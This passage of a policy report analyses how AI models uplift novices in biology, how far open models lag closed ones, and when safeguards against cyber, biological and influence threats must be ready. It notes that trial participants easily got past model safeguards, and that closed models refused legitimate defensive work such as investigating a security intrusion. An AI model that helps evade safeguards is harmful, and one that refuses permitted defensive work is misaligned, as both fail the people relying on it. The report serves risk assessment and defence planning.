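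Newer models made a much larger difference. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between working with AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, each did longer tasks under one of these two conditions. Participants could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

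Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than a threefold increase. The paper reports a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of success rates.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%. They also beat experts on a test about dangerous human pathogens, 41.3% to 31.0%, but scored lower than experts on general molecular biology, 25.3% to 32.5%. All three results come from the same ten people, who each answered many questions, so the results are better evidence about the questions than about how beginners in general would do.

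The models often did better without a human. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of beginners who used models. Some participants seem to have lost marks because they didn't trust a model's correct answer. Access to a capable model therefore doesn't give someone all of its ability, even when the whole task is on a screen.

The models were no help on one long virology problem, for which the researchers had given both groups the scientific paper they needed. The internet-only group scored 58%, and the group with models scored 53%. Mistakes in the instructions and refusals by some models make this result less reliable, but it suggests that much of the models' benefit on other problems came from finding the right information.

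Safeguards did little to stop participants. Almost 90% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them.

### Beginners at the bench

UK AISI has studied beginners both on paper and in the laboratory. In its protocol-writing study, described earlier, a frontier model gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of success. The uncertainty range was 2.8 to 7.9, well above the value of 1 that would mean no effect. UK AISI also had some AI-written protocols tested in a laboratory to check its marking scheme.

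The paper's laboratory results are harder to assess. It reports that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it does not say how many people took part, which models they used or how a group without a model did. More determined participants may have used the model more, so their determination could explain their success.

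*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment so far, the 153-person trial mentioned earlier. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, recruited people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered between June and August 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

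Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and four hours of practice with AI models, but no instruction in laboratory techniques. They had to work out which materials to order from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring liquids, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

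The main measure was whether a participant completed the three middle tasks, which model the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI models (5.2%) did so, compared with five without them (6.6%).

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial cannot show whether the models helped. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

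Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did it about six days sooner. Participants with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so this benefit could also be due to chance.

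More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher. The organisers had expected this task to be hard because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells. The result would be surprising if bodily skill were the main barrier. Nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, so a lack of training slows most people down but does not stop everyone.

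The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy equipment, or combine the tasks into one project, and they were given materials for the later tasks.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The DNA assembly task showed most clearly how the models could fail. Participants first had to choose the right fragments and a method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then had to assemble the DNA by hand.

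The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having ordered the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) made the DNA correctly, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reported what participants had written in their notebooks and what they had asked the models. Many had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones.

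| Participants in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Ordered any materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Made the DNA correctly | 12 |

Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If the models had given all 60 people a workable plan and the same share had succeeded, about 25 would have made the DNA. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But it suggests that the models' mistakes caused many failures that the original analysis would have attributed to poor lab technique.

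The mistakes are consistent with the original paper, which observed that models often gave wrong sequences and materials for this task. Beginners could not tell that these were wrong. The models gave reasonably good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, for which good guidance was also easy to find online.

The written tests and the laboratory trial therefore need not contradict each other. A written test scores the model's first answer to a precise question from an expert. In the laboratory, a beginner has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer, carry out the instructions and describe what went wrong. An error at any stage can ruin weeks of work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that tests based on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting results of ordinary laboratory work.

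The studies also measured different kinds of success. A beginner can score well on multiple-choice questions by copying a model's answers, but completing the core sequence required three difficult tasks. The internet alone was also more useful in the laboratory than on the written tests, because people could watch someone else do the work. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

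UK AISI found that people who used the model more did better, but the randomised Active Site trial found no such link. Growing cells was the only task in the trial with enough successes to check, and neither the amount of AI use nor the number of images uploaded predicted who succeeded at it. Unless UK AISI publishes more about its studies, the randomised trial deserves more weight.

### How far open models trail in biology

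SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026 on four tests of biological knowledge. In November, the AI company Reflection ran similar tests on its new model, Beam, and 12 other open-weight models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the results. The human scores in the table are SecureBio's baselines from experts, who mostly answered questions in their own fields.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Best open model | Experts |
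|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 61.0% (Beam) | 31% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 21–22% |

The virology scores are not comparable, because GPT-5.5 took the full test with images and the open models took a newer, text-only version. The pathogen test had also changed. The other two tests allow a rough estimate of the lag.

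On molecular biology, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5 about three months after GPT-5.5 came out. Qwen 3.8 Max also beat it, and the lag was even shorter if Qwen was released before Kimi K3. Claude Opus 4, a much older closed model, scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but it refused more than half of the questions, so its score is weak evidence of its ability.

On World-Class Biology, which tests rare expert knowledge, none of the 13 open models Reflection tested had matched GPT-5.5 seven months after its release. Earlier OpenAI models scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they agreed to answer, so the true lag could be longer. But Reflection used a panel of open models to mark the answers, and their marking may have been stricter or more lenient than SecureBio's. Reflection also didn't test Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out that month.

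Both tests are short, so the choice of questions alone gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points on the 200-question test and about 5 on the 96-question test. The differences between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 are about that size, so neither difference is convincing. The safest conclusion is that the best open models have biological knowledge similar to that of closed models released roughly three to seven months earlier, which is about the same lag as in general ability and hacking.

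These results count against the idea that biological skill spreads more slowly between models because the knowledge is tacit. Developers who catch up in general capability also seem to catch up in written biology, as the rival hypothesis predicts. It is less clear whether open models are equally good with images, which a beginner in a laboratory would often need help with. Most questions in the current virology test include images, and Reflection left those questions out.

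Open models have also overtaken the closed ones that beginners used in the 2025 studies. Seven of the 13 open models scored above 49.2% on molecular biology, the best result for a model working alone in the study by Zhang and colleagues. This comparison assumes that the two versions of the test are similar. Anyone can now download a model with at least as much written knowledge as those in the trials, so if beginners still struggle to get results, lack of access to such a model is not the reason.

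### What could shorten the delay in the laboratory

Nobody has measured how long it takes, once a model has a skill, for a beginner to use that skill successfully in the laboratory. The delay depends on people, materials and laboratories, so better models can remove only part of it.

Newer models should give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly worded questions better. The study evaluated the models' advice but did not test how well people perform with it. The most useful next study would repeat the Active Site experiment with 2026 models, which no published trial has done.

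Such a trial could change expert opinion. Before the first one, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, overestimating both. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely. They expect a smaller increase in risk than in laboratory success, which makes sense if skill is only one of several obstacles.

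Beginners learn a physical technique more easily by watching it than by reading about it, but they can already watch videos on YouTube. An AI model would add something new only if it could use video of the user to point out mistakes. By mid-2025, models had begun to outperform experts at diagnosing problems from photographs in UK AISI's tests, where the experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks. In the Active Site trial, however, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. No trial has tested guidance from live video.

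Automated laboratories could make manual skill unnecessary, and models can already program some of the equipment. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 did better than the typical expert at writing code for a liquid-handling robot. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a robot and laboratory instruments, though people still did the bench work. Together with GPT-5's 36,000 automated experiments at Ginkgo, these results show that a model can direct routine work in a well-equipped laboratory.

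It does not show that an outsider could do the same. *LabVLA* (2026) trained a model to control laboratory robots, but tested it mostly in simulation and on four simple tasks with one real robot arm. The paper describes a substantial gap between these tests and reliable laboratory work. Real laboratories also have contamination, inconsistent materials and unexpected faults. Automation would make up for an attacker's lack of skill, but an attacker without robots would depend on a company that runs experiments for remote customers, and that company could check who the customer is and what they have ordered.

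Trained people may benefit from AI models sooner than beginners do. A working biologist already has the hands-on skill, often has a laboratory, and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. They may lack judgement in an unfamiliar specialty, which is the kind of tacit knowledge that models are best at putting into words. In about 22 hours of questioning GPT-5.5, SecureBio's specialists found that it often withheld practical details but still gave high-level direction. They thought the missing details would limit how much it helped beginners, but that the direction might still be useful to experienced researchers.

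Researchers have measured this benefit only in written protocols. In tests that Anthropic published in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote clearly better protocols with AI models than with the internet alone, but even the best protocols were not fully workable. No published trial seems to have tested whether AI helps trained biologists succeed in a laboratory. The Active Site result therefore provides little evidence about trained biologists, who need the least help.

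## When safeguards have to be ready

Someone who downloads a capable model can use it to attack a badly protected network within days, but may need far longer to get results in a laboratory. Defenders therefore have more time to prepare for some capabilities than for others. Toner argues that governments should make full use of this time rather than try to stop the spread permanently.

Toner's adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do, and it ends when the capability is widely available. A government can lengthen the buffer by improving forecasts so that it starts earlier, or by delaying its end through limited measures, such as persuading developers to hold back open releases for a while. Toner considers AI companies' uplift trials useful for forecasting. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with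 known biological threats, and she concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

Toner's distinction between the moving frontier and a fixed level of ability also separates two kinds of policy. Policies that target the frontier, such as a rule that developers of the most advanced models must report test results, stay manageable because they only ever affect a few companies. Policies that target a fixed capability try to keep it from people who would misuse it, which gets harder every year because of the access effect.

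Toner illustrates the problem by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept falling. At first, inspectors would need to watch only a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The same measure can work for one target and fail for the other. Export controls on chips may limit how many groups can build a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, but they won't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. Toner applies her argument only to misuse. She is less confident that societies can adapt to models that escape human control, because no society has dealt with one before.

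### A timing rule

Toner's idea can be turned into a simple rule, which is this report's own. A safeguard is ready in time if:

L ≤ W + D + F

L is the lead time, the number of months from starting work on the safeguard to having it in place. W is advance warning, the time between starting that work and the first closed model having the capability. D is the lag before an open-weight model matches that model. F is the further delay while people acquire the skills, materials or audience they need to do harm.

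The examples below are illustrative, with all times in months.

| Safeguard | W | D | F | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0 | 6 | 1 | 12 | 5 months late |
| Biological, no further delay | 0 | 6 | 0 | 24 | 18 months late |
| Biological, long further delay | 0 | 6 | 24 | 24 | 6 months early |

Defenders could close the five-month gap in the cyber example by starting five months earlier, finishing in seven months instead of twelve, or persuading developers to delay open releases by five months. In the biological example, the safeguard is ready in time only if F is at least 18 months. Nobody has measured F, and its possible values span 24 months, far more than the uncertainty in the model lag. Better laboratory trials would therefore help planners more than a more precise estimate of the model lag.

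W is negative if work starts only after the closed model exists. D can also be shorter than the measured lag, because some attackers get closed models through resellers or find ways around the models' filters. If a developer keeps a model to itself for several months but tells defenders what it can do, those months count towards W.

The rule also treats a safeguard as either ready or not, although most take effect gradually. A fix that half of all companies have installed protects only that half. L should therefore mean the time it takes to protect some chosen share of the targets. Attackers can look for the organisations that take longest to protect.

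### Finding flaws and fixing them

To close a security flaw, someone has to find it and confirm that it is real, the software's developers have to write a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. AI has sped up the first step much more than the others.

The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing. Since early April 2026, Anthropic has used it to give selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can find flaws in important software before attackers have similar models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the total at no fewer than 129,000 verified flaws by July. Anthropic based this figure on a survey of only some partners and considers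 it an undercount.

Fixes have come much more slowly, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or 6%, according to Anthropic's public count (quoted in Openwall, 2026). The table shows the figures for 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

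| Open-source findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, but duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Listed, but not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported and not recorded as fixed | 4,866 |
| Recorded as fixed | 217 |

According to the security company VulnCheck, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the 5,083 listed flaws that Anthropic had reported, a smaller share than in May. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since September, while adding nearly 12,000 findings.

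These numbers probably understate how useful the programme is, because they leave out fixes that maintainers made without announcing them and fixes to the partners' own software. Companies can fix their own code quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers used another Anthropic model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

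In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. But by then maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The average presumably leaves out the flaws still waiting for a fix, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical fix will take.

There are too few people to check the flaws that AI finds. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. It then began letting maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not security flaws, and he confirmed six as minor flaws. A tool that finds more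 flaws can therefore increase the lead time volunteers need, because they have to sort through its mistakes.

Sceptics also question how much the flaws matter. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. Perhaps most were not worth attacking, or defenders fixed the valuable ones first. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic had released too little data for outsiders to judge (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

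A fix protects only those who install it. The software industry usually waits about 45 days after a fix appears before publishing the details of the flaw, so that users have time to update, but many take longer. The median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to use is 87 days, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Attackers are faster, and the security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

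The two companies probably studied different sets of flaws, but a rough calculation shows how large the gap could be. Suppose organisations install a fix at a constant rate, with half of those still exposed installing it every 87 days. After a week, only about 5% would be protected. Reaching 90% would take 87 × log₂ 10, or about 289 days. That is about nine and a half months, not much less than the twelve months in the illustrative example.

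Power grids and water systems can take far longer to patch. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes software that operators leave unpatched for years or even decades. Some systems can't stop running for an update, some depend on old programs, and some use software whose developer has gone out of business. No realistic delay in releasing open models would give these operators enough time. They need protection that doesn't depend on patching every flaw, such as safer default settings, a second login check and detailed logs of network activity.

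They also need plans for what to do if an attack succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that hackers could damage large electrical transformers, which can take years to replace. A spare transformer also takes a long time to get, but a utility can order one without knowing which flaw an attacker will use.

### How much of a head start defenders had

Early access works much like a longer buffer, because defenders can use a strong model before attackers have one. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and UK AISI found it about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking networks. The first 50 Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview since early April, so their head start was about seven months. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company invited about 150 more organisations on 2 June, which gave them at most five months.

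The comparison is imperfect because AISI tested attacks on networks, while Glasswing partners mostly searched for unknown flaws. Kimi may still trail Mythos at finding such flaws, in which case the head start has not ended.

Anthropic gave other security teams new access options on 6 October, four weeks before Kimi's weights appeared. It now offers vetted organisations three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's systems. Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions and is for a few organisations that test safety systems.

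In a test of 50 hacking tasks, the usual safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50. Safeguards at the Defense level blocked 46, and those at the Red Team level blocked none. At the Red Team level, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. By checking who their customers are, developers can therefore give trusted people a model's full ability while keeping it from everyone else. But a defender who needs to reproduce an attack may find the lowest access level too restrictive.

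OpenAI has a similar programme, called Daybreak, which gives defenders a version of GPT-5.5 adapted for security work, according to Anti-Abuse.

Money for repairs is much scarcer than access to models. When Glasswing began, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits. It also donated $4 million to open-source organisations, partly to help maintainers respond, as described in the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Partners can use the credits to write fixes as well as find flaws, but they don't pay volunteers to check reports. Since finding flaws is no longer the slowest step, more money for maintainers would probably shorten the lead time more than further credits.

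Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call such programmes important but insufficient. They worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which often have nobody who could use a powerful model for defence. These organisations also need the most time to prepare. A head start for 200 others helps them only indirectly, through better-protected software that they still have to install.

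Organisations with good security also have limited time to prepare, perhaps several months to a year. Two closed OpenAI models can now break into Zero Energy, AISI's network with no planted weaknesses, and AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed models during 2027.

### Protection against outbreaks

In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, expected other developers to match the model within months, and some of them to publish their models' weights. Adler (2025) pointed out in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* that American law could not stop a foreign company from doing so.

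He was largely right about written knowledge. By November 2026, several open-weight models outscored the closed models that beginners had used in the 2025 laboratory trial. Under the timing rule, W and D have run out for that level of skill, and only F remains. The trial suggests that F was not zero for beginners using the closed models, but it provides little evidence about trained biologists or newer models.

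One safeguard limits access to materials by screening orders for custom-made DNA. Many researchers buy this DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Many suppliers already screen orders, but an attacker needs only one that doesn't, and getting the rest to join takes time.

American policy on DNA synthesis screening shows how long a safeguard can take. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 called for screening rules, which were due to apply to federally funded buyers from spring 2025, about 18 months later. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace them. A government can spend a year and a half on a safeguard that needs no new invention and then have to start again. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a more recent collection of essays by American and Chinese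 experts, Michael O'Hanlon still lists screening people who use DNA synthesis tools as a promising idea.

Protective equipment works against many different germs, so governments can stock it without waiting to learn what a model can do. The main obstacle is keeping up the spending. The US gave out most of the high-grade masks in its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced them when Covid arrived more than ten years later.

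Vaccines are harder to prepare because a government can't stockpile one for a virus that nobody has seen. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine eleven months later. That was unusually fast, and most people waited longer for a dose. Toner suggests investing in treatments that work against whole groups of viruses and in factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. Such factories have to exist before an outbreak, so their construction time counts towards L. The timing rule leaves out the months spent developing and producing the vaccine, when people are already falling ill.

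The rule therefore needs a definition of "ready" for biology. Masks and early detection might slow an outbreak within weeks, but a vaccine would take many months even with the factories in place. A country that has only vaccine factories is less prepared than the rule would suggest.

### Protection against influence campaigns

For persuasion, the lag between closed and open models hardly matters, because closed models rarely refuse to argue for ordinary political positions. The buffer is almost entirely F, the time an operator needs to find an audience. A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience, so its F is close to zero.

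*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts safeguards by the point at which they interrupt harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or riskier, defence stops the use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For election manipulation, the paper's examples of avoidance are criminal penalties and checks that social media accounts belong to real people. Its examples of defence are public information campaigns, labels showing where content came from, and tools that detect AI-generated material. Remedies include open investigations and, in extreme cases, rerunning the election.

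These measures have very different lead times. An election authority can run an information campaign within weeks, but a new criminal law may take a year or more and then has to survive court challenges. Romania used the most drastic remedy in December 2024, when its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after reports of a covert online campaign. The country voted again the following May, which was fast for such a large undertaking, but the rerun did serious political damage.

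Some proposed defences, such as labels and detection tools, may help against a fake video but do little against a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate using true facts. Pilz and colleagues add that protecting people from manipulation might require monitoring their private conversations, which many would consider worse than the manipulation itself.

Election dates are usually known years ahead, so planners know when these safeguards have to be ready. The weeks before a vote matter most, because most of the persuasive effect fades within months.

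### Restrict access or adapt

Hendrycks and colleagues make the fullest case for keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other "rogue actors". They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, recording every sale and transfer. Chips could also check their own location and switch themselves off if someone smuggled them abroad. AI companies would protect their weights against theft by terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is unrealistic to protect them against the most capable states. Filters and identity checks would protect the models that companies offer to the public.

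Their reason is that attackers have the advantage in both biology and attacks on critical infrastructure. A virus copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and a hacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. They accept that people should share a technology widely if it mainly helps defenders, but want limits on technology that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If a technology favours attackers but can do only local harm, they consider it debatable whether to limit it.

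Toner mainly objects that this plan targets a fixed capability. If the cost of a capability keeps falling, inspectors will have to watch more and more people to contain it, and will still fail. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that computing power predicts a model's performance with a correlation above 95%, so limiting chips limits what rogue actors can do. That correlation shows that more compute makes better models at a given time, but the falling costs described earlier show that a given skill won't always need as much compute. Chip controls also do little to stop someone who downloads a finished model and rents a server for an afternoon.

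Hendrycks and colleagues also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. Developers have already released several open-weight models that outscore expert virologists on written tests. A ban could still cover models that reliably help beginners in the laboratory, but governments would need to agree on a test for that ability before the first such model came out.

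Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that containing AI would work, and they also object to the powers it would require. They call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal law-making. They fear that a government determined to contain AI would have to license models, ban open weights and control what researchers publish, and would want the same powers over the next technology. They cite the American government's attempts in the 1990s to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

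Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their best example is software that automatically searches for security flaws. Such tools are free to download and have outperformed people at parts of this work for years. Yet they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts look for gaps in these controls.

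The comparison with older tools is more reassuring about finding flaws than about fixing them. Glasswing's backlog suggests that defenders can have the better tool and still be slow to benefit. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that early internet worms caused great damage before defences improved, and that teenagers could bring down major websites. Societies could recover from that damage, but they might not be able to accept a similar period of learning by experience with engineered viruses.

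Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to act early on capabilities that strongly favour attackers. They doubt, for example, that even a very good protein model could quickly find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. When a better model doesn't guarantee a better defence against a capability, governments may need to have the means to limit its spread ready before it appears. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to justify this kind of precaution most carefully. The main disagreement is over whether test results are enough to justify restrictions before anyone has been harmed. If a catastrophe could happen only once, waiting for proof would leave no time to build safeguards, so governments have to give test results more weight than they would for ordinary crime.

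On other points, the two sides are closer than they sound. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that restriction is not a permanent solution, but say it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stock protective equipment. They would also rather make developers partly liable for serious misuse than require a licence for each model. Toner supports short delays to open releases. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls a modest measure and think testing models before release could give defenders more time.

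Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions can gain only a few months, resilience should be the priority. The timing rule supports this only in part. In the illustrative cyber example, a five-month delay is just enough for the safeguard to be ready in time. In the worst biological example, the same delay would still leave the safeguard 13 months late. A short restriction helps most when defenders have nearly finished, and helps little if nobody is using the time.

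That last condition is the weak point of every plan that relies on adaptation. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US federal government is poor at what adaptation requires, which is passing laws, funding local organisations and coordinating many agencies. Restricting a handful of companies is easier, which is part of its appeal. Bernardi and colleagues note that climate policy faces a similar choice between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world, and that about 27% of climate finance goes to preparation. They do not suggest a figure for AI, but most work on the risks of advanced AI has focused on the models themselves.

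Neither approach works well in one country alone. Adler wants the United States to require safety testing and to seek an agreement with China. In the Brookings collection, Kyle Chan suggests shared rules on what models may help with, so that attackers can't choose the country with the weaker safeguards. He also proposes exchanging information about people who try to misuse models. O'Hanlon warns that such agreements are hard to verify, because biological laboratories and computers are much harder to spot than nuclear plants. A country can stockpile masks and better protect its hospitals without a foreign agreement, which is a practical advantage of adaptation.

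### One release carries several capabilities

A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights releases its capabilities in hacking, biology, persuasion and autonomous work on the same day. The developer can't hold one of them back until society is ready for it, so the capability with the shortest buffer might determine when the release is safe.

The decision should depend on the largest shortfall, which is a safeguard's lead time minus the buffer. The buffer alone is not enough because safeguards also take different amounts of time to prepare. In the illustrative examples, the cyber buffer is 7 months and the biological buffer is between 6 and 30 months. Cyber usually has the shorter buffer, but its safeguard is only 5 months late. When F is less than 13 months, the biological safeguard is more than 5 months late, so a developer who waited 5 months would have the cyber safeguard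 ready but would release the model too early for biology.

The possible damage matters too. A developer might accept a three-month delay in a safeguard against online fraud but not a two-week delay in one against a pandemic.

Developers can partly separate the capabilities by leaving some data out of training. If filtering works better for biology than for hacking, as the limited evidence suggests, a developer could remove the most dangerous biology and time the release by when the cyber safeguard is ready. It could also offer the model as a closed service first, with checks on customers, and publish the weights later. Pilz and colleagues recommend giving weights only to responsible researchers when a model is dangerous enough, because nobody can undo a public release.

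Delaying the release of a downloadable model helps only if other developers wait as long. Withholding gpt-oss would have changed little, because people could already download a comparable model. Once any developer publishes a model with a given skill, the time to prepare safeguards runs out for everyone. A company's decision to publish therefore affects safety much more when it is well ahead of other open developers than when its model matches what people can already download.

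Waiting also hurts defenders. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the July intrusion because closed models refused to help. Vetted access could meet some of that need, but a small hospital or a volunteer maintainer may find it easier to download a model than to apply for access.

### Models that improve after release

The timing rule assumes that a capability appears first in a closed model and reaches open ones later. That assumption would fail in a case Toner mentions, where someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in public use much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no lag. In the illustrative cyber example, D would fall from six months to zero, and the safeguard would be 11 months late instead of five.

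Several results described earlier show how this could happen. A larger token budget lengthened a closed model's time horizon for hacking, a reward model made a small open model more persuasive, and attackers use programs such as Artex to get more out of existing models. None of these improvements required training a new frontier model, and a program like Artex can spread as fast as any other file.

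Restrictions on chips or new releases would do little to limit such improvements, because the weights are already public. Evaluators can get some warning by retesting old open models whenever a better tool appears. They should also test new models with more computing time and better software than a typical user has today. If a model comes close to a dangerous level under those conditions, defenders can start work before anyone publishes a technique that would bring it to that level.

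Researchers who discover such a technique can also give defenders time by telling them first, as they already do with security flaws. Epoch AI's team reported the previously unknown Firefox flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it. A new way to make models better at hacking is harder to handle than a single flaw, because no one company can fix it and someone else may soon find it independently. But a few months' notice would still let security companies test their products against the improved models.

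Some improvements will help defenders too. For example, a program that lets an open model complete longer jobs could also check and install software fixes. But a criminal can start using it the day it is released, while a hospital may first have to test it, train its staff and schedule a time when its systems can safely restart.
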